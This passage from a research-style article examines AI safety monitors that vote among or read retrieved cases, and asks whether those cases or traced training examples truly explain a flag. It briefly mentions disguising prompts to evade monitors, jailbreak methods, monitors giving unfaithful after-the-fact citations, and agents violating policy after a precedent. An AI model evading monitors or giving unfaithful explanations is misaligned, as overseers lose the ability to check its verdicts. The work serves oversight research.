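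Su and colleagues compare this method with their own direct search. For the nearest-neighbour vote, the search lists the stored cases that share the verdict's label, nearest first. It deletes them one at a time, recounting the votes after each deletion, until the verdict flips. This takes less than a second per item because a vote needs no retraining. For the tree and the clusters, the search deletes cases in batches and refits the rule after each batch. In the ToxiGen results below, coverage is the share of test items for which a method proposed a set of cases to delete, and correctness is the share for which deleting that set flipped the verdict.

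| Rule and search | Coverage | Correctness | Median size of working sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Yang and colleagues' fast method | 27.5% | 27.1% | 51 |
| Logistic regression, Yang and colleagues' slow method | 27.5% | 26.5% | 33 |
| Decision tree, direct search | 12.0% | 12.0% | 24 |
| Clusters, direct search | 100% | 100% | 6,377 |
| Five-case vote, direct search | 100% | 100% | 211 |

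The medians are not directly comparable because they include only the deletions that flipped a verdict. The tree's median of 24 covers only the 12% of items that a deletion within one leaf could flip, whereas the vote's median of 211 covers every item. The clusters' median of 6,377 is more than nine-tenths of the training set. It is also larger than either cluster, and the published search procedure does not explain why.

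The logistic regression rows understate what Yang and colleagues' approach can do. When Su and colleagues reran the fast method on a set of tweets, it found a set whose deletion flipped the prediction for 89.5% of the items. It did much worse on e-SNLI, a three-label task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Both methods proposed sets for about 90% of items there, but deleting them flipped the prediction less than 0.4% of the time. Anyone basing an appeal on an estimated set should first check that deleting it changes the verdict.

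### What 211 cases mean for one person's challenge

When the five nearest stored cases vote between two labels, we can calculate the exact minimum number of cases that must be removed to flip the verdict. The verdict flips when three of the five nearest remaining cases carry the opposite label. This requires removing all but two of the supporting cases that are nearer than the third-nearest opposing case.

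In the plain vote on the lock question, the five nearest cases are one allowed and four flagged, and the sixth is allowed. If the seventh is flagged and the eighth is allowed, five flagged cases are nearer than the third allowed one. Three of those five must be removed to change the verdict to allowed, and any three will do.

For a set of 211, there must be 213 supporting cases nearer than the third opposing one, and any 211 of them would form such a set. A flagged user therefore cannot point to one stored case and show that it decided the verdict. They would have to discredit nearly the whole neighbourhood, which one person has no realistic chance of doing. Library size is not the cause, since the e-SNLI library had nearly 80 times as many cases but its median set for the vote was only 77.5.

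Disputing the labels of stored cases is much easier than disputing their presence. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, found that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples could always flip a prediction in the simple two-label classifiers they studied. Flipping a five-case vote takes far fewer changes. A relabelled case stays among the five, so three new labels are always enough, and one is enough when the vote was three to two.

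Users can use the label count to find which decisions to dispute, while a reviewer hearing the appeal can use the deletion count to see how much other support the verdict has. If three of the five nearest labels were wrong and another 200 flagged cases lie just beyond them, correcting the three would flip the verdict, but the reviewer might still reasonably think the flag was right. A deletion count of three would mean that the verdict had very little support.

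Even a successful deletion leaves part of a case's influence in place. Su and colleagues trained the language model on all the cases, then deleted some from the vote without changing the embeddings. The deleted cases had already helped determine which items the model places close together. The search therefore shows what happens when cases leave the library, but not what the monitor would have done if it had never learned from them. If a biased reviewer had mislabelled 211 posts, removing them from the vote would not undo their effect on the distances. To do that, the operator would have to retrain the model and recompute every embedding.

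### A vote with a model that never trained on the cases

kNNGuard largely avoids this problem because it uses an existing language model and leaves its weights unchanged. The operator supplies the 100 labelled prompts, and Abdelfattah and colleagues report that building the library from them takes about eight seconds. A corrected label can therefore take effect almost at once, though so can a label that someone has tampered with.

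The small library still affects the distances. Ronchetti explains that kNNGuard rescales each number in the model's internal activations by its average and spread across the stored prompts. It then gives more weight to the layers where the allowed and rejected prompts are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Deleting a prompt slightly changes the averages, spreads and layer weights, so it can change the score of an item that prompt never voted on.

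kNNGuard computes its final score from two votes, one over activations and one over sentence embeddings. If one score is more than 0.1 further from 0.5 than the other, kNNGuard uses that score alone. Otherwise, it blends the two. For example, an activation score of 0.90 and an embedding score of 0.35 are 0.40 and 0.15 away from 0.5, so the final score is 0.90. If the embedding score were 0.15, the distances would differ by only 0.05, and kNNGuard would blend the two scores into 0.55. A faithful display has to record which votes counted. It also has to cover up to ten lists of neighbours, because the nine layers and the sentence embedding each select their own 13 cases.

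Abdelfattah and colleagues report that kNNGuard averaged an F1 of 87.4 across six domains, against 82.7 for Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 and 79.2 for Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2, two monitors trained for the purpose. They ran each of these two only on the domains relevant to it, so the averages are not fully comparable. kNNGuard took about 47 milliseconds per prompt, and the other two took 126 and 455.

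Much of the lead comes from deciding whether a prompt is on topic. kNNGuard scored 99.1 on coding instructions, 99.3 on code outputs and 95.3 on medical prompts. The other three domains are general safety, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). If 87.4 is a plain average of all six domains, these three average about 77. That is slightly below the Safety Guard figure, although the two figures may cover different domains. Abdelfattah and colleagues also found these three domains harder, but report that kNNGuard balanced missed attacks and false alarms more consistently than its rivals.

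With so few stored prompts, performance depends heavily on which ones are selected. When Ronchetti replaced half of a library of short prompts with long ones, detection of harmful content in long inputs improved, but the combined score on short inputs fell from 0.746 to 0.700 with one language model and from 0.810 to 0.791 with another. Ronchetti attributes the drop to rescaling long and short prompts together. The mixed library also had half as many short prompts, which may have contributed. Keeping two libraries and choosing between them by input length avoided the loss.

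### The vote is open to inspection, but the distance is not

An auditor can recompute the vote by hand, but the distances between cases come from a neural network that is as hard to inspect as the monitor the vote replaced.

The way a monitor measures distance between cases can matter more than the cases themselves. Ronchetti also tested whether kNNGuard could detect answers that a supplied passage does not support. On short inputs, the vote over internal activations scored above 0.99 with both language models, while the vote over sentence embeddings scored between 0.51 and 0.52, barely better than chance. Both votes used the same 100 stored cases, labels and voting rule, so the gap came from the distances alone.

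A display of neighbours can also hide which parts of the input the distance calculation leaves out. The sentence encoder in kNNGuard reads only the first 256 tokens of an input. In Ronchetti's longest test items, the passage came first, so the encoder never read the answer being judged. A reviewer who saw the full text of each neighbour would have no reason to suspect this.

In some designs, the network may have largely determined the verdict before the stored cases vote. Su and colleagues, in their experiments with general-purpose language models, first reduced each embedding to the output of a logistic regression. With two labels, that output is a single number, in effect a toxicity score. The "nearest" cases are those with the most similar scores, and they may have nothing else in common with the item. The same concern applies less strongly to kNNGuard, whose activations come from a model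 instructed to classify the prompt. Two prompts may be close together because the model has already classified them alike.

Every case in such a vote is used to reach the verdict, and changing enough of their labels would change the outcome. But if the retrieved cases for the lock question were about bicycle theft and tax fraud, the vote alone could not show why they counted as similar. The flagged user could challenge the labels of those cases but would have no comparable way to challenge their selection. An operator has to test separately whether people would agree that the cases are similar.

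## When a language model reads retrieved cases, do they decide its verdict?

A nearest-neighbour vote uses only the labels and distances of the stored cases. A retrieved-case judge also has their text, so on the lock question it could use the fact that the locked-out tenant mentions living in the flat and the user does not. But no fixed rule connects its verdict to the cases. Whatever the cases contain, the verdict could come from what the language model learned about burglary in training, or from a written policy if its prompt contains one.

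### Two cases from each side

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a retrieved-case judge built at Meta and tested on prompts for image generators. A search program compares the new prompt's embedding with those in a library of 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe cases, and fetches the two nearest cases of each kind. Each case comes with its label and a short explanation, which a larger language model, Llama 3 70B, wrote with access to the label. All four cases go into the prompt of a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned to answer "safe" or "unsafe".

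For the lock question, the two allowed cases would be the tenant's and the sixth-nearest case from the deletion test. The two flagged cases would be the question about leaving no marks and one of the two at distance 0.25. Since there are always two of each, counting labels gives a tie, and the model has to judge which cases the prompt resembles more. One clear advantage of the design is that a reviewer always sees the nearest opposing cases.

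The examples that Chen and colleagues print also show how small the differences between "safe" and "unsafe" cases can be. One training prompt, about a surgeon whose steady hand guides a scalpel, is labelled "unsafe". A stored case about a surgeon's steady hand is also labelled "unsafe", on the grounds that surgery might trigger self-harm, but a stored case about a surgeon's *confident* hand is labelled "safe". In another example, an unsafe case about an old man telling stories of his youth has an error message instead of an explanation. Anyone who reads the cases can spot such faults, which is an advantage of this kind of monitor.

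### New cases without retraining

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. A perfect monitor scores 1. On prompts from the same collection as the training data, Class-RAG scored 1.000, but so did the same Llama model fine-tuned without retrieval. The two models' scores differed only when the researchers disguised the prompts with typos, stray spaces, look-alike characters and similar tricks. Averaged over the clean prompts and eight disguised versions, Class-RAG scored 0.938, the Llama model 0.908, and an older, smaller Meta classifier 0.840.

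The cases mattered far more on unfamiliar data. Chen and colleagues added 1,691 cases to the library without changing the model. The cases came from the validation portions of I2P++, which mixes unsafe image prompts with ordinary photo captions, and Unsafe Diffusion, another collection of image prompts. The researchers estimate that such an update takes minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining.

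| Cases in the prompt | I2P++, clean | I2P++, average with disguises | Unsafe Diffusion, clean | Unsafe Diffusion, average with disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.303 | 0.959 | 0.932 |
| Four from the original library | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.917 | 0.914 |
| Four from the enlarged library | 0.791 | 0.677 | 0.985 | 0.974 |

In the middle row, where the library did not fit the traffic, the monitor did worse than with no cases at all. Fine-tuning had always paired each prompt with cases from the same collection as the prompt, so the model had little chance to learn when to ignore them.

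The jump from 0.229 to 0.791 is good evidence that an operator can quickly adapt such a monitor to a known kind of traffic, but weaker evidence about new kinds of harm. The added cases came from the same collections as the test prompts, and in I2P++ the harmful and harmless prompts have different origins, so a few photo captions labelled "safe" might have led the model to recognise captions. Still, adding more cases kept improving the results. On I2P++, adding 212 cases raised the average score to 0.501 and adding 850 raised it to 0.577. Putting eight cases in the prompt instead of four raised it from 0.677 to 0.721, but made the prompt longer for every verdict.

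### What happened when the labels changed sides

A better score means the cases influenced some verdicts, but it doesn't show which ones. To find out whether the model follows its cases, Chen and colleagues ran a label-swap test on the original collection. They gave every case in the library the opposite label, removed the explanations, and had the model judge the test prompts again.

| Correct label | First verdict | "Unsafe" after the swap | "Safe" after the swap |
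|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 8,142 | 39 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 3 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 7,961 | 1,115 |

Verdicts changed to "unsafe" on 99.49% of safe prompts, but to "safe" on only 12.29% of unsafe prompts. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3 having memorised unsafe content during its safety training. Their own fine-tuning on 61,128 labelled prompts could have had the same effect. Either way, the results are consistent with the monitor flagging a prompt if its text looks harmful or if a close case is labelled unsafe.

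This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the cases to contest a verdict, because users contest flags, and the flags depended least on the cases. Suppose the operator had told the senders of these unsafe prompts that they were flagged because of similar cases, meaning that the cases' labels changed the outcome. That explanation would have been false about seven times in eight.

Most of those flags were right, but the users who matter most here are those whose harmless prompts the monitor flagged by mistake. The test contained only three such prompts, far too few to learn from, and all three stayed flagged. We can also run the test in reverse. With the swapped library, the monitor flags 8,142 harmless prompts that it would allow if the labels were correct. Correcting the labels can therefore reverse a wrong flag that they caused, but it will probably not change one that comes from how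 the model classifies the text itself. The operator sees the same screen in both cases and can tell them apart only by changing the labels and running that item again.

The test has two gaps. It swapped every label at once, while a user will usually dispute one or two. It also removed the explanations at the same time, with no separate run that removed only them. In normal use, each explanation supports its case's label and may strengthen its effect. A reviewer who corrects a label should therefore rewrite the explanation too, or the model will read a case marked "safe" with an explanation of why it is unsafe.

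### A citation that comes after the verdict

Chen and colleagues present the retrieved cases and explanations as a source of transparency. They trained the model to write its verdict first, then cite the cases that informed it, then give its reasoning, an order they chose for speed. In use, the model produces only the first token, so it never writes the citation. The system takes the probability of "unsafe" as its score.

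An operator could let the model continue after its verdict and write citations, but those citations cannot have influenced the verdict. The citations in the training data didn't record what a model had used either. Llama 3 70B wrote them when given the prompt, the four cases and the correct label, so the smaller model learned to imitate another model's justification of a known answer. Its citations might well look convincing, as Command R+'s did when Wallat and colleagues planted matching phrases in irrelevant passages.

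### How much does the model add to a vote?

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, compared the labels a language model gives after reading cases with those from a plain vote among the same cases. The models classified sentences from party manifestos, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and news reports of protests in the United States. The table gives the test F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Mistral 7B, a small open model.

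| Texts | Definitions only | Definitions and nearest cases | Vote among the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto sentences | 0.404 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
| Political violence | 0.548 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| Protests | 0.658 | 0.677 | 0.649 |

On the first two tasks, the vote alone recovered between 74% and 93% of the improvement from retrieval. (On protests, the improvement was too small for the ratio to mean much.) Most of the benefit came from the labels of similar texts, and an operator could get that part without a language model.

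The model was most useful when the retrieved cases disagreed. On the manifesto sentences where the top two labels were closest to tied, Mistral was right 47.6% of the time and the vote 28.9%. When all the retrieved cases had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral 83.1%. An operator might therefore use the vote when the cases all agree and the model only when they don't. An auditor could then recompute many of the monitor's verdicts by hand, although agreement among cases that only loosely resemble the input would still be poor grounds for a verdict.

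Mishra and colleagues also tried retrieving an equal number of cases from each category, much as Class-RAG does. This usually performed worse than retrieving the nearest cases regardless of label. On the violence reports, with 24 cases in the prompt, Mistral scored 0.719 with balanced retrieval and 0.782 without it. Showing cases from both sides may similarly reduce Class-RAG's performance, but a monitor with two labels and a model trained on balanced sets could behave differently.

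Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, measured how closely a language model's answers match a vote over the labels of the same examples. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With ten examples, the kappa between GPT-4o-mini and the vote was 0.87 on one collection of news stories and 0.67 on another. It was only 0.33 and 0.30 on two collections of offensive language, the closest of their six datasets to a monitor's work. On the second of these, the vote was right 46% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 70%, so the model must have used something other than a count of labels.

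Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that the model relies on the examples when they are relevant to the item and otherwise falls back on what it learned in training. A human annotator marked whether examples were relevant, and datasets where more of the examples were relevant tended to have higher agreement, with a correlation of 0.73 for ten examples and 0.80 for twenty. The evidence is thin, since with six datasets even a correlation of 0.80 has a p-value of about 0.06, and Narnoli and Surdeanu point out that they have not established causation. One of the offensive-language collections also fits the explanation poorly, since about three quarters of its examples were relevant but the kappa on the annotated sample was 0.39.

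If they are right, the displayed cases explain a verdict least well when the library contains nothing similar.

### When the cases and the written policy disagree

A model that judges using retrieved cases often also has a written policy in its prompt. The policy and the cases normally support the same verdict, so nobody can tell which one the model is following. Mishra and colleagues separated their effects by making the two conflict.

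The researchers first gave the models no cases and attached each category's definition to another category's name. If the definition of a rally appears under the name "march", for example, a model that follows the definitions will label a report of a rally "march". On the protest reports, 10.75% of Mistral's answers matched the new definitions and 55.80% matched the original ones. On the manifestos, the figures were 3.24% and 30.25%, and most of the remaining answers matched neither. Fine-tuning on human labels made both models they tested give the original answers more often on all three tasks.

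Next they added retrieved cases and swapped the labels of two common categories, such as "protest" and "rally". The table shows what share of the model's earlier test-set verdicts in those two categories switched to the other category.

| Model and texts | Swapped cases only | Swapped cases with the original definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, manifestos | 45% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B, protests | 64% | 44% |
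| Mistral 7B, violence | 70% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, manifestos | 71% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, protests | 69% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, violence | 89% | 79% |

Including the development set, the swap changed between 44% and 91% of verdicts when the model had only the cases, and between 9% and 80% when it also had the definitions. The definitions always weakened the effect of the cases, but by very different amounts. Part of the reduction may come from the list of valid labels that came with the definitions.

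The last conflict most resembles an operator changing its policy. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of two categories, then either left the old labels on the cases or changed them to match. On the violence reports, Llama scored 0.392 under the new policy with the old labels and 0.793 with matching ones. Across all models and tasks, relabelling the cases raised the test score by 0.114 to 0.401. When they moved every definition to a different category, Mistral scored at most 0.025 with the old labels and between 0.485 and 0.704 with the new ones.

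Suppose an operator rewrites its policy to allow general questions about locks but leaves five years of flagged lock questions in the library. The monitor may keep enforcing the old rule, so a flagged user who correctly quotes the new policy could still lose an appeal. The fix is to relabel the affected cases on the day the policy changes. How often a safety monitor would behave this way is uncertain, because the experiments used political texts and consistent swaps, and they do not show what a single mislabelled case would do.

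Other studies disagree about whether language models follow swapped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) inverted the labels on examples of sentiment and of inference between sentences, and argues that small models cannot follow them. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested learned tasks with flipped labels, including one in which "hate" became "non-hate". Class-RAG followed the swapped labels on harmless prompts and mostly ignored them on harmful ones. An auditor who pooled the two groups would report that about half the verdicts changed and would miss this difference.

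### The text of a case can work against its label

The text of a case can affect the verdict too. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model read past cases without their outcomes before it decided a new application. Cases that deserved approval made approval of the new application less likely. One possible reason is contrast: strong past cases raise the standard for the next one. Cases that deserved refusal did not detectably make approval more likely.

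On the lock question, this could make the user's best precedent count against them. The tenant explained the situation and the user did not, so the user's question may look more suspicious beside the tenant's than it would alone. Removing the tenant's case would then make a flag less likely, so a deletion test would detect the problem, though a label-swap test would miss it.

Similarity to an earlier case can also make a monitor more lenient. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that had correctly released one item and then met a similar-looking item that the rules restricted. In a pooled test of seven models, violations depended on the action the agent had taken on the earlier item. One precedent was enough to produce the effect, and four added little. These precedents were the agent's own recent actions, not cases from a library, so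 the effect may be weaker in a model that judges using retrieved cases. A reviewer who checked the precedent for a wrong label would find nothing to fix, because the earlier decision was correct.

### What newer monitors report

Recent work on retrieval-based monitors mostly promotes their accuracy, speed and easy updates. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that retrieves known attacks from a database and uses them to infer the harmful request hidden in a suspicious prompt and the trick that hides it. They report that this makes two strong jailbreak methods, PAP and PAIR, much less effective, while the monitor still rejects few harmless queries. Operators can add newly discovered attacks without training and can choose how strict the monitor should be. The inferred request could be valuable in an appeal, because a user can more easily answer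 "that is not what I asked" than dispute a similarity score. But better detection is no evidence that the inference is correct in a given case, or that the verdict depended on it.

*FORTRESS* (Chang and Tsai, 2025) combines retrieval with a language model and a measure of how statistically unusual a prompt is. The paper reports an F1 of 91.6 across nine safety benchmarks, at more than five times the speed of leading fine-tuned classifiers. The system changes the weight of its signals from prompt to prompt, relying on similarity for known threats and on unusualness for new ones. Retrieved cases can help explain flags for known threats. But if a prompt was flagged mainly for being unusual, a list of its nearest cases would mislead the reader, so the decision record should include the weights.

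The same cases can help one model much more than another. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), retrieved precedents raised the exact-match score of the model Jev by 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points in three evaluations. A second model, Laya, gained much less. On a test of community rules, Laya with precedents alone scored 47.3, while a program that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50.0. An operator who replaces a monitor's model therefore has to repeat the label-swap test, even if the library stays the same.

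*Case as Judge* (2026) avoids the problem by going back to a vote among the stored cases. A case votes only if the new item meets that case's own similarity threshold. The labels of the voting cases determine the verdict, and auditors can read the stored reasons, which do not affect it. This design makes clear which cases counted, but the operator loses the advantage a language model has when the cases disagree.

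### Are written reasons any better?

A monitor's written reasoning can contradict its verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens. In under-enforcement, the reasoning identifies a harmful request but the verdict is "safe". In over-enforcement, the reasoning supports allowing the request but the verdict is "harmful". A reader can see either contradiction without access to the model. Retrieved cases that did not affect the verdict are harder to spot, particularly when the display always contains two from each side.

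Wang and colleagues trained a monitor to make its reasoning and verdicts more consistent. They gave a larger model requests with the correct verdicts and had it write the reasons, then trained the monitor only on examples in which the reasons applied the policy properly and led to the verdict. A second stage of training pushed the monitor's internal activations for the reasoning and the verdict towards the relationship they have in consistent examples. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the average consistency grade on user prompts, given by another language model, rose from 8.02 to 9.39 out of 10, and F1 rose from 69.94 to 81.58. An earlier reasoning monitor, GuardReasoner, had reached an F1 of 80.82.

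Consistency and accuracy were fairly separate. The monitor had a consistency grade of 9.13 and an F1 of 75.90 without the first stage, and almost the same grade, 9.11, but an F1 of 81.10 without the second. Consistency is also a lower standard than faithfulness, because a monitor could get a perfect consistency grade by reaching its verdict first and then writing a reason to match.

Unlike generated reasons, retrieved cases can give a model information it lacks, which is how Class-RAG improved its results on I2P++ without retraining. Written reasoning seems to add little accuracy on current benchmarks. Na also trained a small classifier, with 395 million parameters, that gives only a label. It reached an average F1 of 82.90 with about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning monitor. Na acknowledges that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help.

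A monitor can also store a reason with each case. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) tested this in a monitor for images. Removing the stored reasons lowered overall performance by 2%, as much as removing the policy definitions did. The reasons therefore had some influence on the verdicts, so in such a monitor a badly argued reason is worth contesting even if the case's label is correct.

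### Training a model to name what changed its verdict

A retrieved-case judge would be much more useful to a flagged user if its citations named the cases that mattered. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models to do something similar with words and hints. They inserted a word into a question, or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and recorded whether the model's answer changed. Then they rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer and for leaving it out if it had not. Let $I$ be 1 when the insertion changes the answer and $M$ be 1 when the explanation mentions it. The score is the correlation between the two:

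$$\phi = \operatorname{Corr}(I, M)$$

Suppose the insertion changes the answer in 100 of 200 questions. If the explanation mentions it in 80 of those 100 and in 20 of the other 100, the score is 0.6. A model that always or never mentions the insertion gets 0. Scores were close to zero before training, and after training on hints they reached 0.664 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.607 for Qwen3 8B. Models trained only to predict whether an insertion had changed their answer learned to detect the influence but still left it out of their explanations.

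The same reward would suit a monitor. The operator could swap the label of one retrieved case and reward the model for citing that case only if the verdict changes. The model would probably have to train on cases directly, since skill with one kind of insertion barely carried over to the other. The best transfer result was 0.178, and only one of the two models achieved it. Before training, Cheah and colleagues also recorded which insertions were influential, but they never updated that record, so part of the gain may come from the models' answers shifting to match it. An operator would have to repeat the label swaps on the trained monitor before relying on its citations.

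## Can training examples traced after the verdict explain it?

An ordinary classifier does not look up past examples when it classifies an item, but a mislabeled training example can still contribute to a wrong verdict. Training data attribution estimates, after the verdict, how much each training example contributed to it. The operator can then show a reviewer the examples with the highest scores. Showing them usually implies that the verdict would have been different without them, which the operator can test by removing them and retraining the monitor.

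### Three ways to score a training example

The method that needs the least compute compares representations. The operator runs every training example through the monitor and picks those whose internal numbers most resemble the item's. This finds related examples, but *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) points out that it does not establish that they caused the output.

Gradient methods look at how the monitor learned. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its error. The gradient of the loss on one example is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast that loss would rise if the weight rose. When two examples have gradients that point the same way, a training step that reduces the error on one also reduces it on the other. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up this agreement over several moments in training:

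$$\text{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t) \cdot \nabla L(q, \theta_t)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $q$ is the item, $L$ is the loss, $\theta_t$ is the weights at time $t$, and $\eta_t$ is the training step size. Lee and colleagues note that such methods are poor at estimating what would happen if a training example were missing.

Influence functions address that question directly. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. The influence of example $z$ on the monitor's score $f$ for an item is:

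$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

The first term, $\nabla f(\theta)$, measures how the item's score changes with each weight. The last term, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on $z$ pushes the weights. The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse accounts for how the other examples constrain the weights, so the same push moves them less in directions where the loss curves sharply than in directions where it is nearly flat. A positive result means that giving $z$ more weight in training would raise the score, so removing $z$ from a set of $N$ training examples should lower it by about $\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$.

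### The most similar example and the most influential one

Suppose a tiny monitor gives each question a risk score by adding one weight if the question mentions a flat and another if it contains "without the key". It flags any score above 5.5. It learned both weights by minimising squared error on four questions that reviewers had scored from 0 to 10. One reviewer typed 8 instead of 2 for the bicycle question.

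The best fit is a weight of 1 for the flat and 5 for the phrase, so our lock question scores 6 and the monitor flags it.

| Training question | Reviewer's score | Monitor's score | Distance from lock question | Estimated change without it | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How would someone get into a flat without the key?" | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "How do I open my bicycle lock without the key?" | 8 | 5 | 0.29 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
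| "How do I start my car without the key?" | 2 | 5 | 0.29 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| "How do I paint my flat?" | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

This monitor treats the first training question and the lock question as identical, so a similarity search would rank the first training question highest. Deleting that question changes nothing, because the other three questions produce the same two weights. Deleting the bicycle question lowers the lock question's score to 5, and the monitor then allows the lock question. A reviewer who saw only the most similar question would find nothing wrong with it and would miss the typing error.

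The influence function identifies the right question but underestimates the effect of deleting it. The formula describes a tiny change in an example's weight, while deleting the bicycle question removes a quarter of the training data.

TracIn's result depends on which points in training it covers. At the first training step, when both weights are zero, the question about the flat raises the lock question's score by 12 units, and the bicycle question raises it by 8. At the end of training, only the bicycle question still raises it. The question about the flat helped raise the score during training, but the monitor would have reached the same score without it.

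### What retraining found

The most direct test of an attribution method would be to remove training examples one at a time and retrain after each removal, but Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, say this takes a prohibitive amount of compute for language models. Researchers usually remove random groups instead, though this can still take hundreds of retrainings. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, describe dropping a random 1% of the training data, retraining, recording the new loss on a test item, and repeating with other random groups. The method's score is the rank correlation between its predicted losses and the actual losses, where 1 means it ranked the retrained models correctly and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

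Early results for deep networks were poor. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks, often wrong in deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The classical theory assumes a convex loss, which has a single valley, but a deep network's loss has many. The cause of the failures remained in dispute, and *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the metrics and procedures researchers had used to judge the estimates.

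Bae, Ng and colleagues found in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that influence-function estimates for neural networks often match how the existing model would change if it were adjusted to unlearn an example while staying close to its current weights and predictions, rather than the effect of retraining without that example. These estimates can still help an operator find a mislabelled example, but they do not show a flagged user what a monitor trained without the example would have decided.

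Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2021) used a weaker test in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, checking whether the examples a method retrieves meet minimal requirements, such as belonging to the same class as the item. The cosine similarity of gradients did best. In the toy monitor, however, the question about the flat would pass a same-class test even though it had changed nothing.

MAGIC predicted the effects of removing training data and retraining much more accurately than earlier methods did. It computes the influence function exactly, by working backwards through every step of training. For an image classifier, its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the retrained models' losses, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma 2B, a small language model, the correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions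 became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, especially at 20%.

Part of the improvement in what MAGIC can explain comes from narrowing the question to how one particular model would have turned out with different data. Training involves chance, such as the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so two monitors trained on the same data may disagree about a borderline item. Ilyas and Engstrom hold these random factors fixed, which suits an appeal because it concerns a verdict by one particular monitor. An auditor who retrains without fixing them needs several runs on the full data first, as a baseline.

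The main obstacle is that explaining each prediction takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. An operator might do this for a few appeals against a small monitor, but not for every flag. MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in the data weights have well-behaved effects, so many standard training routines need changes first.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to share computation across predictions by measuring combinations of them. With a separate calculation for each of 500 predictions, the correlation was 0.91 for an image classifier and 0.995 for a small language model. With 50 calculations for the same 500 predictions, their best method reached 0.34 and 0.39, and with 100 it reached 0.45 and 0.55. Those correlations were higher than the alternatives achieved with the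 same amount of computation, but much too low for a reviewer to rely on when one person's verdict is at stake.

Even a near-perfect correlation would not guarantee that the examples shown to a reviewer are useful. The tests remove random groups, often of hundreds of examples, and measure changes in loss, whereas a reviewer sees perhaps five examples and wants to know whether the verdict would flip without them. If thousands of examples each contributed a little, the five with the highest scores may be correctly ranked even though removing them would not flip the verdict.

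### Tracing toxic training data

To test attribution on safety data, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary chats, fine-tuned language models on the mixture, and used each method to find the unsafe examples. In a harder version, they added safe refusals of harmful requests, which look much like the unsafe examples until the reply. The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve for Llama 3.1 8B. Random ranking would score about 0.01. LESS is a refined form of gradient similarity, and Wildguard is a trained safety monitor that classifies each example directly.

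| Method | Without safe refusals | With safe refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of representations | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution is highly sensitive to style, even when two examples differ in intent. This is a serious weakness for a safety monitor, because its hardest cases are often pairs like the tenant's question and the burglar's, which share most of their words.

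The scores are also limited evidence of how well these methods explain a single verdict. The researchers gave each method between 10 and 30 reference examples of unsafe behaviour and averaged its scores over all of them. The answers in those examples came from the datasets. When the researchers instead traced harmful answers that a smaller model, Pythia 1B, had given, LESS's score fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on one collection and from 1.000 to 0.002 on another. They attribute this to noise in the gradients of the model's own answers. An operator explaining a mistaken flag is in a similar position, because they have to explain the monitor's own output.

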